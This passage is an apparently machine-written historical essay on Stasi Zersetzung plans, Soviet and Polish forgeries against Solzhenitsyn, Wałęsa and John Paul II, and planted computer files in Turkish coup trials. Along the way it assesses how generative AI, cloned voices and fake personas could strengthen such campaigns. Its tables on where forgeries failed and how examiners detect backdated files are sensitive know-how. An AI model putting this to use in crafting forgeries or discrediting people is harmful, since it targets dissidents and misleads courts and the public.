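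Robert Havemann was a scientist and lifelong communist whom the Nazis had imprisoned. He informed for the Stasi in the 1950s but also criticised the government, and he lost his university post and party membership after giving popular lectures against its policies. In November 1976 he protested in the West German magazine *Der Spiegel* when East Germany stripped the singer Wolf Biermann of his citizenship. After a 40-minute hearing, a court confined him to his property in Grünheide, outside Berlin. The judge had worked with the Stasi since 1963. According to Vollnhals's *Fall Havemann*, a study based on the Stasi's files, the Stasi would have preferred to expel Havemann from the country. The party leadership had approved this but then ruled it out on political grounds.

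On 24 January 1977 Major Wolfgang Reuter submitted a 16-page plan to isolate Havemann and keep him busy with himself and his family. Each task had a named officer and a deadline. Officers were to recruit two new informers from among Havemann's acquaintances, one by June and one by September. They were to find out about his past affairs and whether any of the women could help to compromise him. They were also to look into his wartime record and check again whether he might have collaborated with the Gestapo. The guards were to let through a few people who would give Havemann the impression that they were in touch with the Stasi. This would unsettle him much as a forged accusation of informing would, without the Stasi having to write anything.

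A second plan, signed by a deputy minister, followed on 31 January 1978. Informers were to get close to Havemann's wife, Annedore. The officers wanted to exploit Havemann's jealousy, the couple's quarrels and what they described as her need for other company. The authorities had a medical decision to take away his driving licence, which a doctor who knew him and informed for the Stasi could back up in conversation with him. The same part of the plan in the Stasi-Mediathek proposed "believable rumours", inside and outside the country, that his health had worsened, that he could no longer do scientific work and that he kept repeating outdated ideas. The officers also thought of arranging a real interview on church premises in Grünheide, under a false pretext, so that they could accuse someone there of misusing the premises.

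The plans required little forged material, but they depended on detailed private knowledge. Some of it came from Havemann's own doctor, an informer codenamed "Chef", who carried messages between Havemann and his lawyer during the appeal and told the Stasi about their next steps. A different lawyer, an informer since 1961, was no use to the Stasi because Havemann distrusted him and turned him down.

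The plans also depended on keeping people away from Havemann. The Stasi had cut off his telephone and was stopping nearly all his letters. He could see only his relatives, his doctor, the local pastor and one family across the road. Six officers under Reuter coordinated the case, while up to 200 Stasi employees at a time worked shifts to guard and watch the property. The department responsible for the guards estimated that buying neighbouring plots and building an observation post would cost about 740,000 marks.

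In May 1977 the department reported that Havemann had become unsure of himself, felt hemmed in, was arguing more with his wife and had published no articles in the West in recent weeks. The officers were judging their own operation, but they had little reason to invent their report that Havemann also treated the guards provocatively and tried to make the whole thing look ridiculous. Even without the rumours, a man under guard with no telephone or post would probably have become anxious and quarrelled with his wife.

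By January 1978 the effect had worn off. The second plan, held in the Stasi-Mediathek as *Plan zur weiteren Einschränkung und Verhinderung feindlicher Aktivitäten von Havemann*, opens with the admission that surveillance had not made Havemann give up. Ten days earlier the French newspaper *Le Monde* had printed an interview with him. *Der Spiegel* published another in June, *Le Monde* followed in August, and in October *Der Spiegel* began printing extracts from his new book.

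Havemann had learned to work underground during Nazi rule. He also had help from Lotte Franck, an 87-year-old widow with friends among Western diplomats and journalists. The Stasi listened to her calls but did not dare cut off her telephone, because the Nazis had persecuted her and she was well connected. Its officers knew how Havemann was reaching the West and could have stopped it, but they feared the consequences, which better forgeries would not have changed.

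### The plan against the Pankow peace circle

In October 1981 a peace circle began to meet in the old parish church in Pankow, a district of East Berlin. Within about a year it grew from 15 members to between 35 and 40. The Stasi opened a case on the group in September 1982 under the codename "Virus". On 9 August 1983 its Berlin office proposed measures against the group in the *Plan zur Zersetzung zum OV "Virus"*, now in the Stasi-Mediathek. The officers wanted to reduce attendance, unsettle the leaders and make one married couple "ineffective", a word someone had written by hand in place of "harmless".

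The Stasi's first measure was to send 25 to 30 of its own full-time students to the circle's public events from September, in six groups of five. The students were to argue the government's case so insistently that the regulars would be on the defensive and eventually stay away. Captain Hasse and Lieutenant Kappis had to choose the students, brief them on the circle and its leaders, agree a cover story and arguments before each visit, and collect a written report afterwards. Someone wrote on the plan by hand, asking whether the personnel department had agreed to release the students.

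Printed leaflets gave the students a pretext for turning up, and officers would also hand them to selected parishioners. Kappis and a second lieutenant had about three weeks, until the end of August, to prepare the leaflets alongside their other work. The students' assignment had no end date. The officers could therefore produce the leaflets quickly, but needed dozens of people for months to use them.

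The second measure was an attack on the couple's marriage and on the wife's standing in the parish. According to the plan, the husband had already discovered that his wife was having an affair. An informer codenamed "Horst Hoffmann" was to tell him about an alleged affair in a confidential talk "man to man", to further damage his trust in her. The Stasi reserved Hoffmann's category of informer for people its targets trusted. As in the FBI's marriage letters, the officers were exploiting an existing suspicion, but this husband would hear the story from someone he trusted, who could answer his questions.

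Another informer was to pose as a Jehovah's Witness and call on mostly elderly parishioners. He would talk about the "adulteress", claim that the peace circle promoted free love and show photographs of its members' supposedly loose living. The officers hoped his listeners would then complain to the senior clergyman. The complaints would be genuine and come from people the church knew, and nobody would see a connection with the Stasi.

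The parish was a sensible audience because the peace circle needed its consent to work in the church. LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024), a text from the Brandenburg office for the legacy of the dictatorship, explains that the Stasi chose to discredit the pastor, who was active in the circle. It also describes photomontages that portrayed her husband as a deceived man. These caused unease in the parish, which continued even though she evidently recognised them as an attack and filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown. An image generator could now produce more convincing pictures, but the forgers' main advantage was knowing which parish to show them to and what would shock its older members.

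### What the files record of the outcome

The Stasi closed the Pankow case in May 1988. The Stasi-Mediathek archive's introduction to the final report, *Abschlußbericht zum OV "Virus"*, calls the operation a short-term success because the group almost stopped working. In the autumn of 1989, however, its most active members joined other opposition movements.

The report's own figures cast doubt on whether the covert measures worked quickly. The circle's strongest year was 1983, when 350 people came to one event in May and about 1,250 attended the churches' annual peace festival in November, two months after the students were due to start. The Stasi was not the only possible cause of the circle's later decline. West Germany's parliament accepted new American missiles that November, and peace groups in many places lost momentum after failing to prevent it.

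Officers also had reason not to admit failure in a final report. Directive 1/76 counted Zersetzung as a way of concluding a case, so they could present a group's decline as their own result. They had an incentive to make the group look dangerous, too. According to the Pankow report, the circle's plans for its final phase even included acts of terror.

Other cases combine covert measures with open force. In Weimar the Stasi set out to break up a discussion group with secret searches, observation and informers. After a year and a half it closed the case as a success, according to the Bundesarchiv's *OV "Inspirator"*. By then it had arrested the group's four leading members for writing leaflets calling for a boycott of local elections. Those arrests may explain the group's end better than the informers' work does. In Berlin the Stasi reported that it had dissolved an amateur theatre group in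 September 1987. It had been watching one young man, Benn Roolf, through an informer even during his military service far from the city, according to *Fallbeispiele für Kleingruppen*, teaching material from the BStU, the agency that used to hold the Stasi's files.

### Where the labour went

| Stasi resource | Number |
|---|---|
| Informers in 1989 | about 189,000, or one for every 89 citizens |
| Informers who had the trust of "hostile" people, end of 1988 | about 3,900 |
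| Officers who ran informers | 12,000 to 13,000 |
| Full-time staff for observation and enquiries, end of 1988 | 4,469 |
| Full-time staff dealing with churches, culture and the opposition, October 1989 | almost 1,500 |

The figures here come from the archive's notes. Excluding informers for the foreign intelligence branch, each officer ran about 14 informers on average. Some informers managed others, which suggests that the officers could not manage them all. Of the 461 people in the headquarters department for churches, culture and the opposition, more than 200 ran informers. In the autumn of 1989 this department had 31 operational cases and 59 less formal checks on individuals, or about five employees and 17 informers for each case or check. The department had other duties too, so these ratios overstate the effort per target.

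The notes contain no comparable figure for staff who forged material about East Germans. They mention a specialist department that invented stories and forged documents, but it belonged to the foreign intelligence branch and worked mainly against the West. Inside East Germany, the Stasi seems to have assumed that any case officer could write a letter. This fits the claim that most of the labour went into watching and infiltrating, but the staffing figures are weak evidence for it, because the observation staff also followed foreign diplomats and Western military patrols, and most informers never took part in Zersetzung. The figures also do not show how many people the Stasi subjected to Zersetzung, since an operational case could end in a trial or in nothing.

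The two plans give a better test, because they show what each measure needed.

| Measure | Who carried it out | What a generative model could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing at the peace circle's meetings | 25 to 30 Stasi students | Leaflets, briefings and arguments |
| Telling the husband about an affair | An informer he knew | Very little |
| Visiting parishioners as a Jehovah's Witness | An informer | The photographs |
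| Backing up the loss of Havemann's licence | A doctor who informed | Very little |
| Spreading rumours about Havemann's health | Informers at home, and some channel to the West | Most of the work outside the country |
| Befriending Havemann's wife | Informers | Online conversation, if she could get online |
| Letting suspicious visitors past the guards | The guards | Nothing |
| Researching Havemann's past | Officers | Much of the reading |

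Without informers or other people on the spot, the Stasi could only have done the research and spread the rumours abroad. Even the research depended on human sources for anything not written down.

However, this test has a weakness, because officers designed their plans around what they had, and they had informers almost everywhere. The directive also told them to use informers first. The plans therefore show that the Stasi had informers and preferred to use them, but a service without informers would have written different plans. The FBI often had informants supplying it with facts but still sent its messages by post, and some of its letters appear to have done harm.

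### What digital surveillance can take over from informers

Informers in these operations supplied private facts and carried rumours to people who trusted them. Digital surveillance and a language model together can do much of the work of supplying facts. The Stasi learned about the Havemanns' marriage from people near them, as well as from guards and intercepted letters. Today a security service that breaks into one phone may learn more in a day than an informer could report in a year, because a couple's messages, photographs and movements are usually on their phones, and spyware can turn on the microphone.

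The Stasi had difficulty reading all the material it collected. Its central database went into operation in 1981 and eventually held records on 1.32 million people, but the unit that ran it had about 200 posts, and officers had to enter information in fixed categories. A language model could search ordinary conversation for a person's weaknesses, as it could with the FBI's files. Stasi officers had to do that analysis themselves before every plan, so a model would remove a limit on their methods.

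Spyware would leave the largest gaps in surveillance of the people who interest a secret police most, because they are the most likely to leave their phones at home. Havemann arranged meetings in restaurants, theatres and friends' flats to get around his restrictions. An informer at the table would have heard the conversation, but spyware would have recorded it only if someone had brought an infected phone.

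Spreading rumours is harder to automate. "Horst Hoffmann" could speak to the husband because they already knew each other. A model can imitate a friend's writing or voice, and with a stolen account it can send a message from the friend's own number, but the two friends may discover the deception as soon as they next meet. A secret police service can also invent a friend and keep up the conversation for months. This would work best in groups whose members rarely meet in person, such as scattered exiles, and worst in a parish where people see each other every Sunday.

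AI personas would have some advantages over informers. An informer might feel guilty and confess to the target, which the Stasi regarded as serious damage. The directive also has a section on withdrawing informers from a case without arousing suspicion, whereas a service can just delete a fake account.

Some of the Stasi's measures required physical access. LAkD describes officers who secretly entered flats and sometimes deliberately left a sign that someone had been there. One woman, who kept her flat very tidy, repeatedly found changes she could not explain, and this eventually drove her out of her mind. The Stasi could also use the powers of the state to make people lose their jobs, have them called up for military service or send them to work in a distant town. These measures were real, so they did not have to convince anyone. A state with such powers can use AI to decide where to apply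 them.

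## Forgeries for the public in Poland and the Soviet Union, from defectors, courts and targets

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet and Polish secret police forged material against the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the trade union leader Lech Wałęsa and Pope John Paul II. The forgeries were meant for audiences such as newspaper readers in Paris or the Nobel Committee in Oslo, so they had to get past editors and officials whom no communist service controlled. The Stasi could spread a rumour in an East Berlin parish more easily because it already had someone there to tell it. The evidence for the forgeries includes an article by Solzhenitsyn, notes that a KGB archivist copied in secret, a police laboratory report and the decisions of Polish courts and prosecutors.

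### Letters in Solzhenitsyn's handwriting

In 1972 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began writing in Solzhenitsyn's name to Vasili Orekhov, who ran a small émigré society in Brussels devoted to tsarist military history. According to *Solzhenitsyn v. the KGB*, an article Solzhenitsyn wrote for TIME after the Soviet Union expelled him in February 1974, the forgers at first asked only for information about the First World War, then suggested that Orekhov come to Prague or send a representative. Solzhenitsyn thought the KGB meant to arrest the visitors and build a case that he had links with émigré organisations.

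He published a sample of his real handwriting with a forged one for comparison. He wrote that the copy was not exact but could deceive, and that the forgers were equally good at his signature. They had many samples to copy, because his letters passed through the censor. Their mistakes were in the practical details. Some letters came from an "Ottokar Gorsky" at 1 Revolution Street in Prague, where the Czechoslovak airline and tourist offices were. Gorsky's telephone number belonged to a different district, which housed the Soviet embassy and the Czechoslovak secret police.

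These slips may have made no difference. Solzhenitsyn did not know how far the plot had gone, or what it would have led to if the state had not expelled him. He published the samples because he expected the KGB to imitate his handwriting again.

### The informer called Vetrov

Another forgery presented Solzhenitsyn as a camp informer who denounced fellow prisoners planning an escape from the Ekibastuz labour camp. The camp authorities had in fact asked him to inform, as he had already written in *The Gulag Archipelago*, his history of the Soviet camps, but the KGB invented the denunciation. "The dates are all wrong but it's a good forgery," according to an interview on the website Five Books.

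Much of what historians know about the KGB's campaign against Solzhenitsyn comes from Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who secretly copied files and took his notes to Britain in 1992. According to the Wilson Center's *The Solzhenitsyn Case. Folder 40. The Chekist Anthology* (2007), a summary of those notes, the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, approved a first plan against Solzhenitsyn in the West on 19 September 1974. A more detailed plan in 1975 called for agents to publish material there suggesting that he worked undercover for the KGB. This was the "snitch jacket" tactic the FBI used against the Panthers, aimed at a worldwide audience. In 1978 the KGB and the Stasi prepared an operation called "Vampire-1". The same year, a small West German magazine, *Neue Politik*, published the "confessions" of an agent "Vetrov", supposedly Solzhenitsyn.

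Frank Arnau, a German detective novelist, put his name to the Vetrov story. The Iofe Center's *Arnau Frank (born Heinrich Karl Schmitt)*, an entry in a Russian archive, describes him as a suspected Stasi collaborator whom the KGB drew into its campaign. Arnau died in 1976, before the article appeared, so reporters could not ask him where he had got the document. A Soviet military history journal reprinted his text as late as 1990.

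Yet the same accusation had already appeared in a respected American newspaper, without a forged document. As *The Gulag Archipelago* came out in the West, the *Christian Science Monitor* interviewed a former prisoner who blamed Solzhenitsyn for informing on him. According to TIME's *A Fortress of Newsprint*, Soviet authorities had pressured his former friends and colleagues into denouncing him. *Le Figaro* interviewed his ex-wife, and the *New York Times* and *Le Monde* carried attacks by Soviet writers. An editor could check that the former prisoner existed and had known Solzhenitsyn, but it was much harder to tell whether he was speaking freely.

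A KGB forgery could spread without first appearing in a major newspaper. The CIA's *KGB's Attempt at Political Forgery* explains that the KGB aimed for non-communist publications because the communist press had little credibility, and that even a tiny item was enough. Pro-Soviet papers could then repeat the item as a well-known fact, after which Soviet propaganda broadcast it with the words "As the whole world knows". Mitrokhin's notes describe a similar spread, from *Neue Politik* to major newspapers and magazines in many Western countries.

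### What Mitrokhin's notes can establish

Mitrokhin is a good witness to what the KGB planned. According to the Wilson Center's *Solzhenitsyn, Codenamed Pauk [Spider]. Folder 40. The Chekist Anthology* (2007), a second summary of the same folder, he reproduced the 1974 and 1975 directives word for word, including plans to make Solzhenitsyn's family fear for their safety. The Bukovsky Archive's *Alexander Solzhenitsyn [1967-1978]*, a separate list of Soviet documents, gives some support. It includes a KGB report of 10 June 1975 on Solzhenitsyn's new book and ways to discredit him.

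The notes are much weaker evidence of what the operations achieved. Mitrokhin wrote that the Vetrov article almost ended Solzhenitsyn's career, but he worked in an archive in the Soviet Union and could not observe Western readers. If the claim came from the files, officers were judging their own operation, and they could count a reprint as a success even if it appeared beside a denial. The claim also fits poorly with the rest of Solzhenitsyn's life, since he went on publishing in exile and returned to Russia in 1994. Two summaries of the notes do not corroborate each other, because both rest on the same source.

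### The brothers' talk on Polish television

Wałęsa led Solidarity, the independent trade union that Poland's communist government suppressed in December 1981. On 29 September 1982 his brother Stanisław visited him at Arłamów, where the government was holding him. The visit was officially for Wałęsa's birthday, but its real purpose was to record a short interview for the Western media. The brothers drank and argued while the SB, the Polish secret police, recorded them.

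*„Rozmowa braci”* (Majchrzak 2022) traces how the SB used the recording. Before Wałęsa's release it showed a transcript to Father Alojzy Orszulik, who visited him on behalf of the Polish bishops. Orszulik was a shrewd choice, because in the transcript Wałęsa swears about the Church, accuses it of wanting to stick a knife in his back and talks of throwing Orszulik out. The SB then widened the audience in stages, and on 27 September 1983 state television showed an edited version at prime time as a film called *Pieniądze* ("Money"). The title refers to the other theme of the conversation, more than a million dollars that Wałęsa says he has abroad and cannot be seen to take.

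The voices on the tape were almost certainly real. A police laboratory compared the recording, about 25 minutes long, with 12 minutes of Wałęsa's speech and 10 of his brother's, looking at pitch, rhythm, dialect and habitual grammatical mistakes. In its report of 30 May 1983, it identified both men and described the tape as more than a dozen authentic fragments of one conversation, with gaps where someone had stopped the recorder and no sign of editing. Majchrzak, in *Stenogram tak zwanej rozmowy braci i jej ekspertyza*, points out that the experts did not ask why anyone would stop a recording sixteen times, sometimes after a single sentence. They worked for the state that wanted to discredit Wałęsa, and prosecutors put their report into a tax case against him and his wife.

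The tape was therefore compromising material, and cutting it could change its meaning without anyone imitating a voice. A sentence that was cut might have shown that Wałęsa was joking or quoting an accusation. The Institute of National Remembrance (IPN), the Polish state body that investigates communist crimes, later opened an inquiry into SB officers for making a recording with false content, according to its *Protokół z przesłuchania świadka, byłego funkcjonariusza SB Edwarda G*.

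Majchrzak concludes that the operation failed to compromise Wałęsa. The SB could reach the public on national television at prime time, but many Poles distrusted the channel. A photograph in Przystanek Historia's *Made in MSW* shows "TV news lies" painted on a pavement in Gdańsk during Solidarity's 1981 congress. After martial law the campaign against the opposition included a film called *Who is who*, so viewers of *Pieniądze* had reason to recognise this kind of film. Nobody measured what viewers believed, and Wałęsa's popularity might have protected him even if a trusted broadcaster had shown *Pieniądze*.

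### Papers for the Nobel Committee

The SB also tried to stop Wałęsa from winning the Nobel Peace Prize by forging evidence that he had been a paid informer. The IPN closed its investigation into the forgeries in 2015. According to its *Zakończenie śledztwa w sprawie zbrodni komunistycznych popełnionych w latach 1982–1983*, the Interior Ministry's Bureau of Studies made the papers in 1982 and 1983. The ministry's own handwriting experts examined them as the work went on and found each time that they were not authentic. The ministry eventually destroyed them all.

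An earlier account conflicts with this. When Wałęsa ran for president in 2000, a court had to decide whether he had truthfully denied any link with the secret police. CBS News reported that the court heard a May 1985 ministry report on the use of professional forgers, which said that forged documents had gone to members of the Nobel Committee in 1982. CBS News quoted the judge as referring more cautiously to "a plan to send a letter". The court cleared Wałęsa.

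Officers may have sent copies of something other than the papers that failed the tests. The 1985 report may also have described a delivery that never happened, since its writers had the same reason as the FBI's field offices to report results. The IPN's finding has weaknesses too. Its investigators questioned former officers more than twenty years later, and officers who said they remembered only failed forgeries were admitting to less. No court tested the evidence, because the time limit for prosecution had passed.

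If the IPN is right, the SB was held back by the difficulty of making its forgeries look authentic. Even with a ministry's resources, it could not imitate Wałęsa's handwriting well enough to convince an expert. The FBI never had this problem with its anonymous letters, because an invented "God-fearing klanswoman" has no genuine handwriting to compare. Wałęsa won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1983.

### The files from the minister's house

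In February 2016 Maria Kiszczak, the widow of the interior minister Czesław Kiszczak, offered to sell the IPN some of his papers for 90,000 złotys. They included two files on an informer codenamed "Bolek", covering 1970 to 1976. Wałęsa said the files were forgeries, and the IPN opened an investigation in which he had the status of a victim. According to Radio Kraków, he testified that he had never worked with the SB, signed a report or taken its money.

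Experts from the Sehn Institute, a forensic institute in Kraków, examined 158 documents from the files. They compared them with more than 140 documents attributed to Wałęsa and with the handwriting of ten SB officers. According to the IPN's *Lech Wałęsa stawił się do prokuratury w sprawie o składanie fałszywych zeznań*, their 235-page opinion concluded that Wałęsa had written all of the following:

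- a pledge to cooperate, dated 21 December 1970
- 17 receipts for money
- 34 reports, 29 of them signed "Bolek".

Seven other reports contained both Wałęsa's writing and that of officers, and an officer wrote another entirely. In 2017 the IPN dropped the forgery investigation. Prosecutors later charged Wałęsa with giving false testimony.

On 24 September 2026 Warsaw prosecutors dropped that case as well, partly because of the forgeries of the 1980s. Rzeczpospolita's *Teczki „Bolka”. Śledztwo ws. fałszywych zeznań Wałęsy umorzone* (2026) sets out the argument. More than half of the disputed papers date from December 1970 and 1971, but most of the samples used for comparison come from the 1980s or later. The experts thought the writing of 1976 and 1996 looked completely different, and they linked the two through a few documents from the 1980s that had features of both. But SB officers had testified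 that they were forging Wałęsa's signature and handwriting in those years. The prosecutor therefore could not be sure that the linking documents were genuine, or of anything that depended on them.

She also pointed out that nobody had asked Wałęsa to write a sample in front of an official. He confirmed only two signatures in the 136 comparison documents as his own and said another five were very probably his. His lawyer, Jan Widacki, had already complained to Radio Kraków that comparing texts from the 1970s with much later ones made little forensic sense.

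The Sehn Institute stands by its conclusions in full, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Teczki „Bolka”* (2026). The IPN replied that the decision concerned only Wałęsa's testimony and that the prosecutors had produced no rival expert opinion. The IPN also objected to their suggestion that Wałęsa was close to illiterate in the early 1970s, because his employers' files hold applications he wrote at the time, according to wPolityce.pl's *IPN odpowiada prokuraturze ws. Wałęsy. Mocne słowa o teczkach „Bolka”* (2026). Wałęsa said that he had not held a pen for 15 years after vocational school.

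The prosecutor's doubts are a good reason not to convict a man of lying, but the files are still more likely genuine than forged. No expert has attributed most of the reports to another writer, although the Sehn Institute had writing from ten officers for comparison. If the IPN's 2015 finding is right, the ministry's forgers kept failing with a much smaller batch. But a forgery that fooled the ministry's experts would not appear among those failures. *20 Years after The Lustration of Lech Wałęsa*, a study of the 2000 court decision, argues that the judges were wrong and that the files confirm it. In a separate case, a Warsaw appeal court rejected Wałęsa's suit against the historian Sławomir Cenckiewicz over one of his books, according to Gazeta.pl's *Lech Wałęsa przegrał w sądzie z Cenckiewiczem. "Zrozum wreszcie, prawda musi zwyciężyć"*.

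The question is harder still because the SB may also have circulated genuine documents. An IPN collection includes copies of "Bolek" reports and receipts that the SB circulated in the 1980s to compromise Wałęsa. If these were genuine, the SB was spreading real documents while inventing false ones, and Wałęsa's defenders can now cite the forgeries to dismiss the real ones. After the decision in September, the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, said that the SB had falsified Wałęsa's documents and signatures on a massive scale. Notes From Poland's *Prosecutors drop case in which Wałęsa was accused of lying* (2026) describes how politicised the case has become, with the Law and Justice party critical of Wałęsa and the present government on good terms with him.

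### A dead woman's diary

George Weigel's biography of John Paul II, *The End and the Beginning* (2010), recounts that in 1983 SB officers forged the diary of a dead woman, who could not deny writing it. She had worked for a Catholic weekly in Kraków, and the diary presented her as a former lover of the future pope. The officers hid it in the flat of a priest, Andrzej Bardecki, so that the police could "discover" it in a search. But the officer in charge, Grzegorz Piotrowski, got drunk, crashed his car and told the police who stopped him what he had been doing. Bardecki found the papers before any search took place. A year later Piotrowski was one of the murderers of another priest, Jerzy Popiełuszko.

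This account comes from a biographer, so it is weaker evidence than a laboratory report, and it does not show whether the diary would have convinced anyone. Few people could compare the diary with the woman's own writing, so the forgers avoided the problem that had defeated them with Wałęsa. But they still needed someone to carry it into the flat, and he gave the operation away.

### What a generative model would have repaired

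| Forgery | What went wrong | What a generative model could change |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to Orekhov | False address and telephone number; then the state expelled Solzhenitsyn | It could check the address, but the expulsion would still end the plan |
| Vetrov report | Wrong dates; a minor magazine published it | It could correct the dates, but not win over a better outlet |
| *Pieniądze* | Sixteen gaps; a broadcaster many distrusted | It could fill the gaps in cloned voices, but not make the channel credible |
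| Nobel papers | Handwriting failed expert tests, according to the IPN | It could help with copies, less with originals |
| Diary about John Paul II | The officer in charge talked, and the priest found it | Nothing that mattered |

Errors of idiom are the easiest for a language model to fix. In 1984 someone sent threats signed "Ku Klux Klan" to African and Asian athletes at the Los Angeles Olympics. The CIA attributed them to Soviet forgers who, it said, did not know how real Klan groups identify themselves. It also noted outdated titles and forms in forged American documents. A model can write native-level English and imitate how organisations present themselves in public. It would still get a form wrong if an agency had recently changed it without publishing the change, unless the intelligence service could supply a stolen example.

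Handwriting is harder to fake, because an expert with the original can examine the ink, the paper and the pressure of the pen as well as the shape of the letters. A good image of Wałęsa's writing might have been enough for a photocopy sent to Oslo, but it would not have passed a laboratory examination as a receipt from 1971. If the SB had released only a copy, it would have had to explain why nobody could see the original.

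The wrong dates in the Vetrov report look like a failure to check, since the state that forged it had also run the camp. A model with access to the camp's records and Solzhenitsyn's books could have compared them in minutes, but it could not have supplied facts that only the target knew. Cloned voices would have had the same problem in the brothers' talk, because both speakers were alive and could say what they had really discussed.

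An AI model cannot give a forger the standing of *Le Figaro*, and it could not have made the FBI's gossip columnist print a rumour. Reaching people without such an outlet may not be enough, since *Pieniądze* had a national audience but, in Majchrzak's judgement, failed to compromise Wałęsa.

Solzhenitsyn and Wałęsa were also unusually well placed to rebut forgeries. TIME published Solzhenitsyn's handwriting comparison because he was the most famous living Russian writer, and Wałęsa's denials were news. A local activist who found letters forged in their handwriting would have had no magazine to print a comparison, and perhaps no colleague willing to look at one.

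## Planted and altered computer files, from forensic examinations

A person can publicly deny a forged letter printed in a newspaper, but may have to deny it from prison if police find it on their own computer. Prosecutors in Turkey and India have used such files against army officers, journalists and activists, and examiners later concluded that many of the files had been forged or planted. In a Russian case, the forgers instead published an altered document, which researchers compared with the original.

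### What an examiner can read from a file

Examiners work from a forensic image, a complete copy of a disk that includes remnants of deleted files. They calculate a hash value from it, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that anyone can check later that the copy has not changed. They then look for information that ordinary users rarely see:

- the dates when someone created, changed or last saved a file, which come from the computer's clock and are wrong if the clock is wrong
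- references to the typefaces and file formats of the program that saved a document, which can be present even if no visible text uses them
- the order of events, such as startups and shutdowns, which an examiner can often work out even if all the dates are false
- logs left by an intruder's program, and signs of whether the owner ever opened a file.

Forensic evidence is stronger than testimony, since a retired officer may lie or forget. Two examiners with the same disk image can repeat each other's work and check the findings, even if the defence is paying one of them.

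Forensic examination also has weaknesses. An examiner can often show that a file came from outside but not who put it there. The police usually hold the device, so the defence depends on a court for a copy. An expert may also miss something nobody asked about, as the Polish police laboratory missed the gaps in the Wałęsa tape.

### The Sledgehammer discs

In January 2010 the Turkish newspaper *Taraf* published plans, codenamed Sledgehammer, that army officers had supposedly drawn up in 2003 for a coup against the newly elected government. The plans included bombing an Istanbul mosque, secretly downing a Turkish jet as a provocation, and arresting politicians and journalists. The supposed leader was a retired general, Çetin Doğan. The plans were unsigned computer files on CDs, which a journalist handed to prosecutors together with genuine military discs and recordings.

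*The Plot Against the Generals* (Rodrik 2014) describes how the economist and his wife, Pınar, examined the files. She is General Doğan's daughter, so neither was impartial, but anyone could check their findings. Using only Google, she found dozens of details in the files that did not exist in 2003. Two years later, Doğan's lawyer hired Arsenal Consulting, an American digital forensics firm, which found similar errors in the software.

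| Detail in files dated 2002 or 2003 | Earliest possible date |
|---|---|
| A nationalist organisation that the plotters meant to work with | 2006 |
| References to Calibri, a Microsoft typeface | Mid-2006 |
| References to a new Microsoft file format | Late 2006 |
| A drug company's name after an Italian firm took it over | 2008 |

The last detail gives the latest date, so somebody was still working on the files in 2008 or afterwards.

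Arsenal Consulting's *Preliminary Report* (2012) covers 337 Office documents on three discs. Arsenal found 76 documents with forged dates on discs 11 and 17, of which 67 referred to the typeface and nine to the file format. Someone had written each disc in a single session, supposedly in March 2003, around the time of a genuine army seminar, so officers could not have added newer files to an old disc. According to Boston University, another examiner, Cherne, also found the typeface after weeks of consulting Microsoft representatives and testing old software.

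The forgers had also tried to link the discs to a particular officer through the handwriting on them. Rodrik describes the letters as exact mechanical copies of individual characters in the officer's notebook. Nobody writes a letter exactly the same way every time, so such a close match suggests forgery.

### How the court dealt with the errors

An Istanbul court convicted 325 people on 21 September 2012, six months after Arsenal's report. Hürriyet Daily News' *Evidence in Balyoz case not fabricated, court announces* quotes the court as saying that the traces of newer software appeared because someone had used a 2003 document on a computer with Office 2007. That could happen to a file on a hard drive, but opening a file from a finished disc does not change the disc.

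According to a later decision of Turkey's highest appeals court, Yargıtay (2021), the judges thought the defendants might have deliberately inserted some of the contradictions in case they ever stood trial. On that reasoning, even a forger's obvious mistake could count against the accused.

Rodrik's account suggests that the outcome was settled early. Two days before the trial, the government replaced the presiding judge, who had made some rulings in the defendants' favour. Under the new judge, the court refused requests for experts to look for tampering. Three experts from the state's scientific research body had already produced an analysis that seemed to authenticate the discs, but Rodrik calls that analysis highly misleading.

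In late 2010 investigators searched a naval base at Gölcük and found a hard drive under the floor with more of the plans on it. This strengthened the prosecution's case, because documents from inside a military base were harder to dismiss than a journalist's CDs. But the journalist's source had removed secret papers from an army headquarters, and judges later reasoned that someone able to do that could also have put files into a base.

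In October 2013 the appeals court upheld 237 of the convictions. In June 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled that the trial had been unfair, partly because the judges had accepted all of the prosecution's expert reports and none of the defence's without properly explaining why. The roughly 230 prisoners went free. At the retrial in March 2015 the court found that discs 11 and 17 were certainly forgeries and strongly suspected the other digital evidence. It acquitted 236 defendants, and 229 of those acquittals are now final, according to Turkish Minute's *Turkey’s top appeals court upholds sentences of 6 retired officers*.

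Prosecutors appealed against the other seven acquittals. In 2021 the Yargıtay reversed them because of sound recordings from the seminar, which the defendants had accepted as genuine and in which officers discussed detaining people and taking over local councils. The Yargıtay treated this as a conspiracy that fell short of an attempted coup. It also criticised the retrial court for rejecting all the digital files as a category. Six of the officers received new sentences of between five and seven years in 2023, which the appeals court upheld in April 2025. Like the "Bolek" papers in Poland, the case mixed genuine material with forgery. The genuine recordings can support a conviction, but they don't show that the discs are authentic.

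No court has established who made the discs. Rodrik blames followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen in the police, the judiciary and the army. The government supported the prosecution at first but adopted Rodrik's view after it fell out with Gülen, whose movement denies the accusation. In 2025 a court sentenced three former appeals judges to almost 13 months each for abusing their office in the case. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s top court sentences 3 former judges in controversial coup trial* also reports that the state had dismissed more than 4,000 judges and prosecutors over alleged links to Gülen. Verdicts from a judiciary purged in this way are weak evidence of who forged the files.

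### The OdaTV journalists

In February 2011 Turkish police raided OdaTV, a news site that criticised both the government and the Gülen movement. They arrested the journalist Barış Pehlivan and six others over documents on his computers. The documents linked the journalists to Ergenekon, an alleged secret organisation that prosecutors accused of plotting a coup. Pehlivan spent 19 months in jail, according to IBTimes UK's *Turkish journalist Baris Pehlivan jailed for terrorism was framed by hackers*.

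Arsenal, which Pehlivan's lawyer had brought in, found that someone with physical access to the computers had put the documents on them on the Friday evening before the Monday raid and altered the documents' dates. Arsenal ignored the recorded dates and worked out the order of events from startups, shutdowns and other activity on the computers. According to Motherboard, no OdaTV journalist was in the office that evening.

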